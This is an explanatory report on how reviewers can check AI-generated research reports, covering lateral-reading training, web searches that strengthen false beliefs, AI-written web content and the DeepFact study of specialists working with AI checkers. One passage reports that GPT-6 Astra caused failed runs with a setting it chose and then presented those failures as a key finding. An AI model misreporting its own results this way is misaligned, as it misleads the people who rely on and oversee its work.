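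Training in lateral reading and training in searching for claims both improved discernment slightly, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. On average, lateral reading reduced people's trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims increased their trust in trustworthy ones. A reviewer who learns only lateral reading may get better at rejecting bad sources without becoming more willing to accept good ones.

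Both groups also searched for more information than before, but more searching doesn't guarantee better answers. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that searching made false stories more believable in some experiments. It may also be harder to teach people to search well than to get them to search at all. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), changing a search interface to encourage better queries had limited effect on what people did.

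Two weeks after the German training, the trained groups no longer differed measurably from the control group. Discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, perhaps because taking the first test had made everyone think harder about sources. The training may still have had a lasting benefit too small for the trial to detect.

### Whether the habit lasts

Other follow-ups have produced mixed results. Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2023), in *Debunking "Fake News" on Social Media*, found that brief media literacy training still helped people tell false information from correct after two weeks. Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026), in *Rhyme or reason*, tested a rule of thumb designed to be easy to remember. It worked better than conventional tips at first, but its advantage had gone by the second test.

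The most encouraging evidence comes from CTRL-F, a programme taught in Canadian schools. Like the American civics course, it covers investigating sources, checking claims and tracing information to its original context. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, reports on 2,278 pupils who took it. According to CIVIX's *The Evidence*, pupils read laterally 11 per cent of the time before the programme and 59 per cent a week after it. Six weeks after it ended, they were using lateral reading just as much.

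CIVIX runs the programme and has an interest in its success, but external researchers planned the study and analysed the data. A greater concern is that only 994 of the 2,278 pupils took the delayed test, and their classes may have been unusually committed. The follow-up result also compares pupils' scores with their own earlier scores. In Germany, the control group improved between the two tests without training, so a comparison over time can make the effects of training look more lasting than they are.

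The Canadian pupils also had regular lessons with a teacher and chances to practise, which could explain why they kept the habit. Fendt and colleagues found some support for this. Among the lateral reading studies, an extra 100 minutes of training was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in *g*. Half of all the studies in their meta-analysis gave people about 90 minutes of training or less. Longer courses may differ in other ways too, such as having keener teachers, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

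Six weeks is still a short time for someone who reviews AI research reports as part of their job. They have to keep checking even when the last twenty reports contained nothing alarming and the next one is due in an hour. The results are uneven, so relying on a single training session would be risky. A safer approach is to make the check part of the task, for example by requiring reviewers to record which outside page they consulted about each unfamiliar publisher. This would remind them to check each time, and a manager could see whether they had.

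### Training people to question AI answers

*Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (Islam, Akgun and Billah, 2026) tested a requirement of this kind with AI-written answers. The study randomly assigned students on a data visualisation course to one of three ways of working with a chatbot. One group had to attempt each task before consulting the chatbot. A second could consult it at any time but had to evaluate its output against course materials and explain what they had used. The third could use it however they liked. The study used a small, error-prone AI model so that students would regularly see it fail.

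Among the 42 students who completed all three surveys, average trust in the chatbot at the end of the course, adjusted for differences at the start, was 5.65 for those who had to think first, 6.22 for those who had to verify, and 6.60 for those with no restrictions. Only the difference between the think-first and unrestricted groups was statistically significant. With so few students, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of the verification rule.

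The larger problem is that the study measured students' trust, not how many errors they caught. Trusting a poor chatbot less is probably good, but students who were equally wary of a more accurate one might reject sound answers, as people did after learning about content cues. Thinking first is also difficult for someone reviewing a finished report on an unfamiliar subject. Before reading the report, they could still write down what evidence they expect to see, which might help them notice omissions.

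In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tried a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. It explained why chatbots can give wrong answers that sound convincing, and pupils practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, the 76 pupils who had attended and a comparison group of 40 used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, but half of the suggested questions left out information the chatbot needed.

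Pupils who had attended the workshop were less likely to accept these poor questions. When they did use one, they asked a follow-up 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the other pupils. Their verdicts on whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on the quality of the question, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as a sign of better judgement.

The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the workshop. They state that the workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources. Pupils learned to notice an inadequate answer and ask the chatbot for a better one. This could help a reviewer who finds a gap in an AI research report, but asking the same system a follow-up question is a poor substitute for opening the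 source it cites.

University students seem to know that they should check AI output but are less sure that they can judge it. In a survey reported in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6 per cent of students endorsed checking AI output, but students reported less progress in judging its accuracy. One student said "my judgment is not yet that strong", despite looking up data and citations in authoritative sources.

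## When searching the web strengthens a false belief

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, describes five experiments in which American adults who searched online about false news articles became more likely to believe them. This result conflicts with an assumption behind training in outside checking, that people who look something up will usually end up closer to the truth.

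### Five experiments

Each day, the researchers sent participants the most popular new articles from a mix of mainstream and low-quality news sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Participants chose one of three answers about each article's central claim: it was true, it was false or misleading, or they couldn't tell. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the right answer.

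The first experiment had 3,006 participants. Researchers told a randomly chosen group to look for evidence with a search engine before rating an article, and gave the rest no such instruction. The group told to search was 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, a relative increase of 19 per cent, or roughly from 30 to 36 people in every hundred.

In the next three experiments, people rated an article, then searched and rated it again. One of these used articles that were three to five months old, to allow time for fact-checks to appear, and another used only articles about Covid-19. The fifth experiment went back to comparing separate groups. The table gives the change in the share of people who rated an article as true, in percentage points:

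| Experiment | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, 2019–20 | People told to search and people not told to | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, 2019–20 | Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. The same articles, months later | Same people, before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Covid-19 articles, 2020 | Same people, before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 |
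| 5. New articles, 2021 | People told to search and people not told to | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The last column helps show whether searching made people better at telling true articles from false ones. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose slightly more than belief in false ones, so searching mostly made people more trusting. In the other three it rose less, and in two of those the rise in belief in true articles was too small to distinguish from chance. In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed to "false".

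Searching also raised belief in true articles from low-quality sites more than in true articles from mainstream ones, by 23 points versus 9 in the fifth experiment. People seem to find an obscure site more credible when a search turns up other pages with the same story, whether or not the story is true.

### What the browser recorded

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that saved the top ten Google results for each search. The researchers then looked up the sites' scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100, and counted sites below 60 as unreliable. Among people who searched about a false article, 38 per cent saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15 per cent of those who searched about a true one.

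Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included at least a tenth unreliable links, but not among people who saw only highly rated news sites. This fits the idea that unreliable results caused the rise, but doesn't prove it, because nobody assigned the results at random. People already inclined to believe an article may have typed searches that brought up pages supporting it.

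Search results depended heavily on what people typed. About 9 per cent of searches contained only the article's headline or web address, and 77 per cent of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. Some of that gap comes from searches finding the original article, but with it removed the figures were still 57 and 18 per cent.

One of the false articles warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63 per cent returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" in front of it.

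*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* reanalysed 765 of the searches about false articles. People who ended up believing an article used more of its headline in their searches. Those who recognised it as false searched slightly more often, 1.82 times on average compared with 1.53, and their later searches shared fewer words with the headline. Later searches tended to bring up better-rated sites.

### How repetition passes for confirmation

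Aslett and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a data void, a topic on which a search engine has little reliable material to offer. The famine article shows how a search can go wrong:

1. A site publishes a claim that reliable outlets have not covered. Most false stories never get a fact-check, and those that do may wait days or weeks for one.
2. A reader copies a distinctive phrase from the article, such as "engineered famine", into a search engine.
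3. The search engine looks for pages that match. Reliable outlets write about food prices or famine without using that phrase, so the best matches are sites that share the article's view. Low-quality sites often reuse each other's stories, which adds to the number of matches.
4. The reader sees several pages making the same claim and takes them for separate confirmations.

Psychologists have known for about 50 years that people are more likely to believe something they have seen repeatedly. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why we believe what we click* (2026) describes eight experiments with nearly 1,000 participants, which found that this effect is stronger when people choose the information themselves, even if they only click on a headline. Someone checking a claim makes this kind of choice every time they pick a search result.

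Copied pages can make a reviewer too confident in a claim. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a page is twice as likely to make the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Each independent page then doubles the odds that the claim is true, so four pages raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If three of the pages copied the fourth, they add no evidence, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The reviewer can't tell which probability is right without knowing where the pages got the claim.

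### Limits and contrary results

The experiments covered popular news from 2019 to 2021, and search results change. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* used an AI model to write new searches about 17 of the false articles more than two years after they were published. The results had an average NewsGuard score of about 95, compared with between 83 and 87 in the original data. The paper suggests that publishers had removed some of the false articles and that search engines had pushed others down. The void had partly closed, although the third experiment suggests that a few months isn't long enough.

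The fact-checkers also often disagreed about how to classify the articles, and searching had less effect on belief in the articles that they most agreed were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose label would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Another weakness is that 62 per cent of the people assigned to search in the fifth experiment dropped out, compared with 20 per cent of those not assigned to search. The researchers attributed this to the extension, which switched itself off unless people waited five seconds on each page of results, and they found no important differences between the people who remained in the two groups.

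The most important limit for reviewers is that nobody taught the participants how to search. The instructions asked them for the best evidence from a source they trusted or, if they found none, the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". That could have led some people to the pages that misled them, though an extra experiment with different wording had similar results. Results seem to be better when people are trained. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, the German trial of lateral reading and claim searches, found no sign of such a backfire.

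Searching the web without training doesn't always strengthen a false belief. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after the search. The initial ratings were already low, so many participants may have been looking for reasons to reject the videos.

A short tip is probably not enough to change how people search. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* also tested four tips on 200 people who were checking misleading articles. Of those advised to use their own words, 55 per cent recognised the article as false, compared with 60 per cent of those given no tip. The figure was highest, at 78 per cent, among those advised to read all the search results before writing a query. But the planned statistical test, which compared the quality of the search results people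 got, found no significant difference between the groups.

### Searches that only look independent

Searching the web can also strengthen a false belief in a reviewer who is checking an AI research report. The report may give a precise figure on a narrow subject that few people have written about, and the reviewer can easily copy its wording into a search. One example is the Marlow Institute's claim that school breakfasts cut absence by 40 per cent. A search can fail to test this claim independently in three ways.

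Searching the web using a report's own wording favours pages that use the same words and numbers. The search can also lead back to the report's own source. If a report cites an institute for a 40 per cent fall, a newspaper article giving the same figure looks like a second source, but if the journalist worked from the institute's press release, there is still only one. An AI checker can make the same mistake if it relies on the pages that misled the system that wrote the report.

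Third, the search may return pages that another AI system wrote by summarising the institute's claim or the report itself. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate from a sample of 5.1 million pages that 24 per cent of the web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5 per cent on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6 per cent on those with the most. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports much lower figures for English-language pages, but it also finds far less AI text on .edu and .gov sites than on .com sites.

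Search engines don't filter these pages out. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and found that 43.8 per cent returned at least one site made up mostly of machine-written text in the top ten results. Such sites ranked almost as high as others. The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed every test site written by some of the newest AI models. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 8.4 per cent of pages in first position on Google and 11.7 per cent of those in tenth had text that was at least 80 per cent AI-generated. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, and used the company's own detector.

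One person or company can own several of these sites. He and Govindan found 18 that sent their advertising income to the same account. The 18 sites covered subjects such as recipes and home life, and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. A reader who found the same advice on three of these sites would have no obvious reason to suspect a connection.

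AI search tools also cite AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four of these tools and ran the cited pages through a detector. The detector classified about 16 per cent of the pages they could read as AI-generated, with shares of 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT. It had missed almost a third of the articles in a test set from sites known for AI-written news, so the true shares may be higher. The tools gave ordinary chat answers, so the shares in long research reports could differ.

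Evidence on the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, is mixed. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a study by Kakimov and colleagues, which found that the summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones on topics such as health and money, even after allowing for search rank. But Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the sites cited in the summaries were more credible than the ordinary results on the same page.

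None of these studies counted how often AI-written pages repeat a false claim, and many of the pages may be accurate. But a page written by summarising other pages can't confirm their claims, so a reviewer has to trace the figure on each agreeing page to its original source and count those sources instead of the pages.

### One claim, two queries

Here are two ways to search for evidence on the Marlow claim:

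- **Poor:** breakfast programmes cut pupil absence 40 per cent 12 countries
- **Better:** school breakfast attendance randomised trials systematic review

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* measures how much a query borrows with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together. If *Q* is the set of words in the query and *W* is the set in the claim, then

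*J* = |*Q* ∩ *W*| / |*Q* ∪ *W*|

The claim, "School breakfast programmes cut pupil absence by 40 per cent in 12 countries", has 13 words. The poor query uses ten of them and adds none, so *J* is 10/13, or 0.77. The better query shares only "school" and "breakfast", so *J* is 2/18, or 0.11. The AI-written queries that returned highly rated sites had an average overlap with the headline of about 0.1. A low score doesn't guarantee a good query, since a query about an unrelated topic would score 0.

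Suppose the poor query returns the institute's press release, a newspaper story based on it and two AI-written parenting blogs that repeat the figure. The reviewer sees "40 per cent" four times, all from one origin. The better query returns a review of randomised trials that puts the fall in absence nearer 5 per cent. The poor query is unlikely to find this review, because the review doesn't mention 40 per cent or 12 countries.

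The better query leaves out the figure, so pages with a different figure can match. It also uses the neutral "attendance" instead of "cut absence", which implies that breakfasts help. Adding "randomised trials" helps the reviewer find studies that can show whether breakfasts caused the change, and adding "systematic review" helps find papers that gather many such studies, including those that found no effect. The poor query is still useful for a citation check, because its exact wording helps the reviewer find where the 40 per cent came from.

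## Specialists checking AI research reports alone and with an AI checker

DeepFact, published in March 2026, is the experiment closest to a reviewer's real task. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims in AI-generated research reports on their own subjects. Working alone, the specialists gave the right verdict on 60.8 per cent of the claims for which the researchers already knew the correct verdict. After three rounds of settling disagreements with AI checkers, they were right on 90.9 per cent. The checkers probably account for much of the improvement, but no group of specialists rechecked the claims without them for comparison.

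### Five specialists, fifteen reports

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. All had published as first author and reviewed papers in their area. The researchers chose students because senior academics in pilot work had often paid less attention to fine details.

Each specialist wrote six research questions. OpenAI's deep research, Google's Gemini Deep Research and the open-source OpenDeepResearch answered two each. The specialist then picked one report from each system, choosing the ones they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five specialists, though each judged more than a hundred claims.

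These conditions are better than most reviewers have. In the pilot, someone who studied how to train language models with rewards was slower and made more mistakes on a report about language models that look up documents, even though the two fields are close. People also became less attentive as they worked through a long report.

The specialists judged only about 40 sentences per report, to limit the work. The researchers favoured sentences central to the report's argument and sentences an AI checker had marked as unsupported. In the final labels, 27.0 per cent of the test claims were unsupported, excluding errors the researchers had planted. The figure would probably be lower for sentences picked at random.

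The specialists worked on a screen that showed the report sentence by sentence, next to boxes for a verdict and a short justification. They could jump from a claim to its place in the report, and save their work and return later. The questions had to be answerable from papers, datasets and official reports available online. The appendix doesn't specify a time limit per claim or which search engines or AI tools the specialists could use when working alone. Their pay averaged about $30 an hour, and they knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

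The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, including 323 that the researchers' own annotators checked. On the test set, the first pass took 65.5 per cent of the specialists' time. If the hours were spread evenly over all the claims, a first pass would take about 17 minutes per claim, or 56 hours for a report with 200 claims.

### The hidden claims

The test set had 621 claims, and 143 of them had known answers. Of these, 120 were planted errors, which the researchers made by altering real sentences from the reports. They modelled the changes on mistakes that AI systems had made in the pilot. Here are three of them:

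- A report on antibiotic resistance in soil credited one finding to each of two papers. The altered sentence swapped the papers.
- Another report estimated that about one bacterial cell in 1,000 carried a resistance gene. The altered sentence made it one in 300.
- A report on language learning listed persistence among the factors associated with better listening scores, along with motivation and age. In the altered sentence, persistence was the main factor and the other two had little influence.

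All three altered sentences sound reasonable, so a reader would need to open the underlying studies to be sure they were wrong. The other 23 known-answer claims were true, narrow statements with citations, and an AI model and then a person had confirmed that the source supported each one. When the researchers later showed the specialists how they had made all the known-answer claims, the specialists agreed with 99.3 per cent of the answers.

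Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, although they had reported high confidence in their verdicts. The claims comprised 120 planted errors and 23 true claims, so the specialists caught between 64 and 87 of the errors (53 to 73 per cent), depending on how many of the true claims they judged correctly. Medical peer reviewers caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, but they had to decide for themselves which sentences to question, while these specialists had to give a verdict on every claim they were shown.

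### Settling disputes

After the first pass, the specialists no longer checked claims from scratch. The researchers call the new procedure Audit-then-Score, and each round has four steps:

1. An AI checker looks up evidence on every claim and gives a verdict with reasons.
2. If its verdict matches the one on record, the claim stays as it is. If not, the claim goes back to the specialist as a dispute.
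3. The specialist compares the checker's reasons with those on record, and accepts the new verdict only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The accepted changes go into the record, and a stronger checker challenges it in the next round.

The researchers warned the specialists that their own verdicts and the checker's could be wrong, and didn't tell them how good each checker was. The first checker was SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent. The second and third were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which the researchers built for this task.

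| Round | AI checker | Claims to judge | Share of specialists' time | Right on known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Judging a dispute was quicker than checking a claim from scratch. If the first pass took 17 minutes per claim, a dispute took about nine minutes in round 1 and five in the later rounds. The number of disputes also fell each round. But the specialists were getting to know the reports and the evidence, an advantage that someone who receives a new report every day wouldn't have. The first round also probably had more disputes than usual, because the researchers had used SmolAgents to pick out risky claims.

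The biggest improvement came in round 1, and the researchers break it down claim by claim. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Specialist at first | Checker | Specialist afterwards | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
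| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

The checker was right on 104 of the claims, or 73 per cent. The specialists were right on 87 when working alone and on 115 after seeing the checker's objections, so the combination did better than either alone.

Overreliance was fairly rare. When the specialist was right and the checker was wrong, the specialist switched to the wrong answer in 4 of 23 cases. Specialists also rejected 8 of the checker's 40 good corrections, so they got twice as many claims wrong by keeping their own answer as by accepting the checker's. Having reached and justified a verdict before seeing the checker's gave them some protection against being misled. Many reviewers lack that protection, and someone who reads the checker's answer first may find it harder to disagree.

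A reviewer who can't judge every dispute still benefits from judging some. The researchers replayed the experiment as if the specialists had judged only a random share of the disputes in each round. Accuracy after round 3 was 85.3 per cent when they judged half of the disputes and 76.2 per cent when they judged a quarter.

### What the checker does and costs

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to identify what a sentence refers to. It writes up to five search queries, collects documents through Google and summarises them. It then generates follow-up questions about each document, because a summary may leave out a detail needed for the verdict. If the evidence still isn't good enough, it can search once more before giving its verdict.

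Older checkers mostly compare a claim with the short snippets in search results. On the DeepFact test set, four checkers of this kind were right on between 52.5 and 58.5 per cent of claims. These are the results for the systems that do more research, at OpenAI's prices in December 2025:

| Checker, running on GPT-4.1 | Right verdicts | Cost per claim | Cost for 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 | $232 |
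| DeepFact-Eval, five related claims together | 77.9% | $0.30 | $60 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims together | 76.3% | $0.21 | $42 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 | $124 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 | $36 |

With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval was right 87.2 per cent of the time. At $1.16, it is still much cheaper than a specialist, whose 17 minutes would cost about $8.

The checkers differed greatly in how many unsupported claims they accepted, which these accuracy figures don't show. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly all the supported claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. The test set has about 255 unsupported claims, so GPT-Researcher must have accepted around 180 of them, compared with about 54 for DeepFact-Eval. A reviewer who relied on GPT-Researcher to find errors would have missed most of them, despite its 69 per cent accuracy.

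DeepFact-Eval's own score may be too high. The researchers measured it against the final record, in which specialists had changed some verdicts in response to output from two versions of DeepFact-Eval. Results on other test sets are somewhat reassuring. On ExpertQA, specialists who saw neither verdict rejudged 30 claims on which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the official answer, and they sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. But on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, specialists could settle ten disputes by comparing the evidence, and they preferred DeepFact-Eval's evidence in only four.

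### Help from the checker or a second look

The rise from 60.8 to 90.9 per cent has at least three possible causes. The checkers may have found evidence that the specialists had missed. The specialists may have done better because they looked again. Or they may have become more suspicious, which would raise their scores on a test made up mostly of errors.

Suspicion is a serious possibility because 84 per cent of the known-answer claims were false. A reviewer who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84 per cent, assuming that "contradictory" and "inconclusive" both count as rejection, as they did when the researchers scored the checkers. The specialists scored lower than that alone and after round 1, and only slightly higher after round 2.

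The same problem affects the disputes. On the known-answer claims in round 1, the specialist and the checker disagreed 63 times, and the specialist ended up with the right answer in 51 cases (81 per cent). If the disputed claims had the usual mix of true and false, always choosing the harsher verdict would have worked about as well. The specialists may have weighed the evidence carefully, as the researchers asked, but the scores aren't enough to prove it.

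The scores also can't rule out a high rate of false alarms. After round 3 the specialists were right on 130 of the 143 claims, which leaves 13 mistakes. These could all be planted errors they accepted, or they could all be true claims they rejected, which would be more than half of the 23 true ones. A fairer test would have as many true claims as false ones and report the results for each separately.

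A second look could also explain part of the gain, because the same people went back to the same claims in up to three further rounds. Some of their first mistakes must have come from tiredness. In the German trial of search training, people who had no training also improved between two tests. The specialists used the strongest checker last, after they had had several chances to think about a claim, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of practice. Round 3 was still better than round 2 when the researchers allowed for chance differences between reports, but this result doesn't identify the cause.

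Some evidence suggests that the checkers' reasons mattered. In round 1, specialists changed their answer in 80 per cent of the disputes where they had been wrong, and in 17 per cent of those where they had been right. Random switching wouldn't produce this pattern, although careful rechecking alone might.

In another part of the study, AI checkers judged each other's verdicts, with no people involved. In every pairing, the resulting verdicts were more accurate than the original ones, even when a weaker checker judged a stronger one. Since AI checkers don't tire, this gain probably came from combining two sets of evidence.

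To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to randomly assign specialists to three ways of rechecking claims. The first group would recheck its claims alone, for as long as the other groups spend on the disputed claims. The second would learn which claims the AI checker disputed but not why, since knowing where to look could provide most of the benefit. The third would also see the checker's reasons and sources.

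Suppose the first group corrected 15 of its 56 mistakes and changed 5 of its 87 right answers to wrong ones. It would then be right on 97 of the 143 claims, or 67.8 per cent. In this invented case, looking again would account for 7 of the 19.6 percentage points gained in round 1 and the checker for the other 12.6, but the real split is unknown. Each round would also need new claims with known answers, so that nobody benefited from having seen them before.

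The specialists judged the ordinary claims again about a month later, and 92.7 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same. All the checkers' verdicts and reasons were on the screen, so this second round does not show how the specialists did without help.

The checkers may still have been useful. An organisation that only wants more accurate reports may not care whether the benefit comes from evidence or from a prompt to look again. The difference matters when deciding what to pay for, because a second look takes specialists' time but needs no software. It also matters when designing the tool, since other experiments suggest that giving only a verdict is a poor way to help.

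### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

When the specialist and the checker make the same mistake, there is no dispute to settle, so nobody looks at the claim again and even a better reviewer can't correct it. In round 1, both were wrong on 16 of the known-answer claims, and none of those were corrected.

That is about what chance would produce. The specialists were wrong on 39 per cent of the claims and the checker on 27 per cent, so if their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 15 claims. Specialists and the AI checker therefore seem to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both.

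An AI writer and an AI checker may have much more in common, since they may have learned from the same text and may find the same pages when they search. In one of DeepFact-Eval's failures, a report stated that a team of researchers had proposed training special models to grade long texts, citing another paper's description of the team's work. DeepFact-Eval relied on the same second-hand description and marked the claim as supported. The specialist went back to the team's own paper and found that they had used existing models rather than training special ones.

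A shared blind spot can undo much of a checker's apparent accuracy. Suppose a report has *E* errors, the checker is blind to a share *s* of them, and it catches a share *c* of the rest. The number left is

*E* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

Suppose there are 40 errors and the checker catches 75 per cent of those it can detect. If there are no shared blind spots, 10 errors remain. If shared blind spots keep the checker from detecting half of the errors, 25 remain, made up of those 20 and 5 of the other 20.

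Planted errors are a poor way to measure *s*. In DeepFact, people chose which facts to change, so the errors were not ones the AI system had made when writing the report. A checker could catch most planted errors and still miss the system's own mistakes. All the checkers in the dispute rounds ran on OpenAI models, and an OpenAI system wrote a third of the reports. Comparing the checkers' results on those reports with their results on the rest would be a first test, though five reports from each system is a very small sample.

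A system that reviews its own report might repeat its mistakes, and newer models still make serious ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on how much text they could use too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone checking its write-up against the results would find that the 22 per cent was correct, and would have to look at the settings to discover that the low limit had caused the failures.

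A model that misinterprets its own results might still detect that a cited page gives a different number, if it is told to open the page and compare the numbers. A checker from another company won't help much if both systems rely on the same bad source. The specialist in the grading example caught the error by opening a document that neither the report nor the checker had used.

### How researchers check when nobody asks them to

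The DeepFact specialists had a list of claims, a box to fill in for each one and a financial reason to be careful. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, studied checking without any of these. They watched 16 researchers (11 PhD students and five postdocs) use AI chatbots for tasks they had already planned. Each person worked for half an hour while thinking aloud, then answered questions. Participants learned only afterwards that the study was about checking.

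What people already knew strongly influenced whether they checked. They became suspicious when an answer conflicted with something they remembered, and those who asked for a summary of a paper they knew would check parts of it. People often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, even though someone who knows nothing about a paper is least able to spot a false statement about it.

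Six participants noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that the chatbot had named the wrong version of an AI model but decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". The same person did check where a dataset came from, because that was central to the task. Six people put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues worry that these later checks may never happen.

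A successful check could lead a participant to skip later ones. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations from chatbots before, looked up a quotation and found it in the source, split between two sentences. They then accepted the next two quotations without looking them up, and never went back to the first. Finding one real quotation is little evidence that the others are real, and the same is true of references in a bibliography.

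The checks often went wrong. Some links led to missing or unrelated pages. People who searched a paper for the chatbot's wording found nothing when the chatbot had rephrased the passage, and one succeeded only after shortening "mind perception theory" to "mind perception". Another participant threw out a potentially useful study because the research tool Consensus had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. An audit of the finished work wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the study would be missing from it.

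A study of sixteen people can't show how common any of this is, and it could detect quick decisions not to check only when participants mentioned them. The participants were also using ordinary chat answers instead of long research reports. But the study suggests that DeepFact's 60.8 per cent may be too high for everyday reviewing, where many claims are never checked.

Some participants checked one chatbot's answers against another's. One remarked that "we have some common answer". Such agreement is weak evidence if both chatbots make the same mistakes, as with web pages that copy each other. Another participant, who wanted to understand a formula, asked ChatGPT for a worked example and then ran the numbers in a programming environment, which would calculate the values without relying on a chatbot.

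## What a checking tool should show the reviewer

A checking tool can show a reviewer the whole source, a few passages from it, search results, a written explanation, a verdict, or several of these. Experiments that compare them mostly favour passages that people can read and judge for themselves. Verdicts and explanations help more when the tool is right, but they also make people more likely to accept its mistakes. The DeepFact specialists, who improved with AI checkers, received verdicts, reasons and sources together, so we can't tell from their results which of these helped.

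### Explanations from ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, which stood in for a search engine's results. A third saw the claims with an explanation, including a verdict, from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

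People were right 74 per cent of the time with the explanation and 73 per cent with the paragraphs, compared with 59 per cent without help. The explanation took them about one minute per claim and the paragraphs two and a half. That looks like a clear win for the explanation, until the claims are sorted by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
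|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

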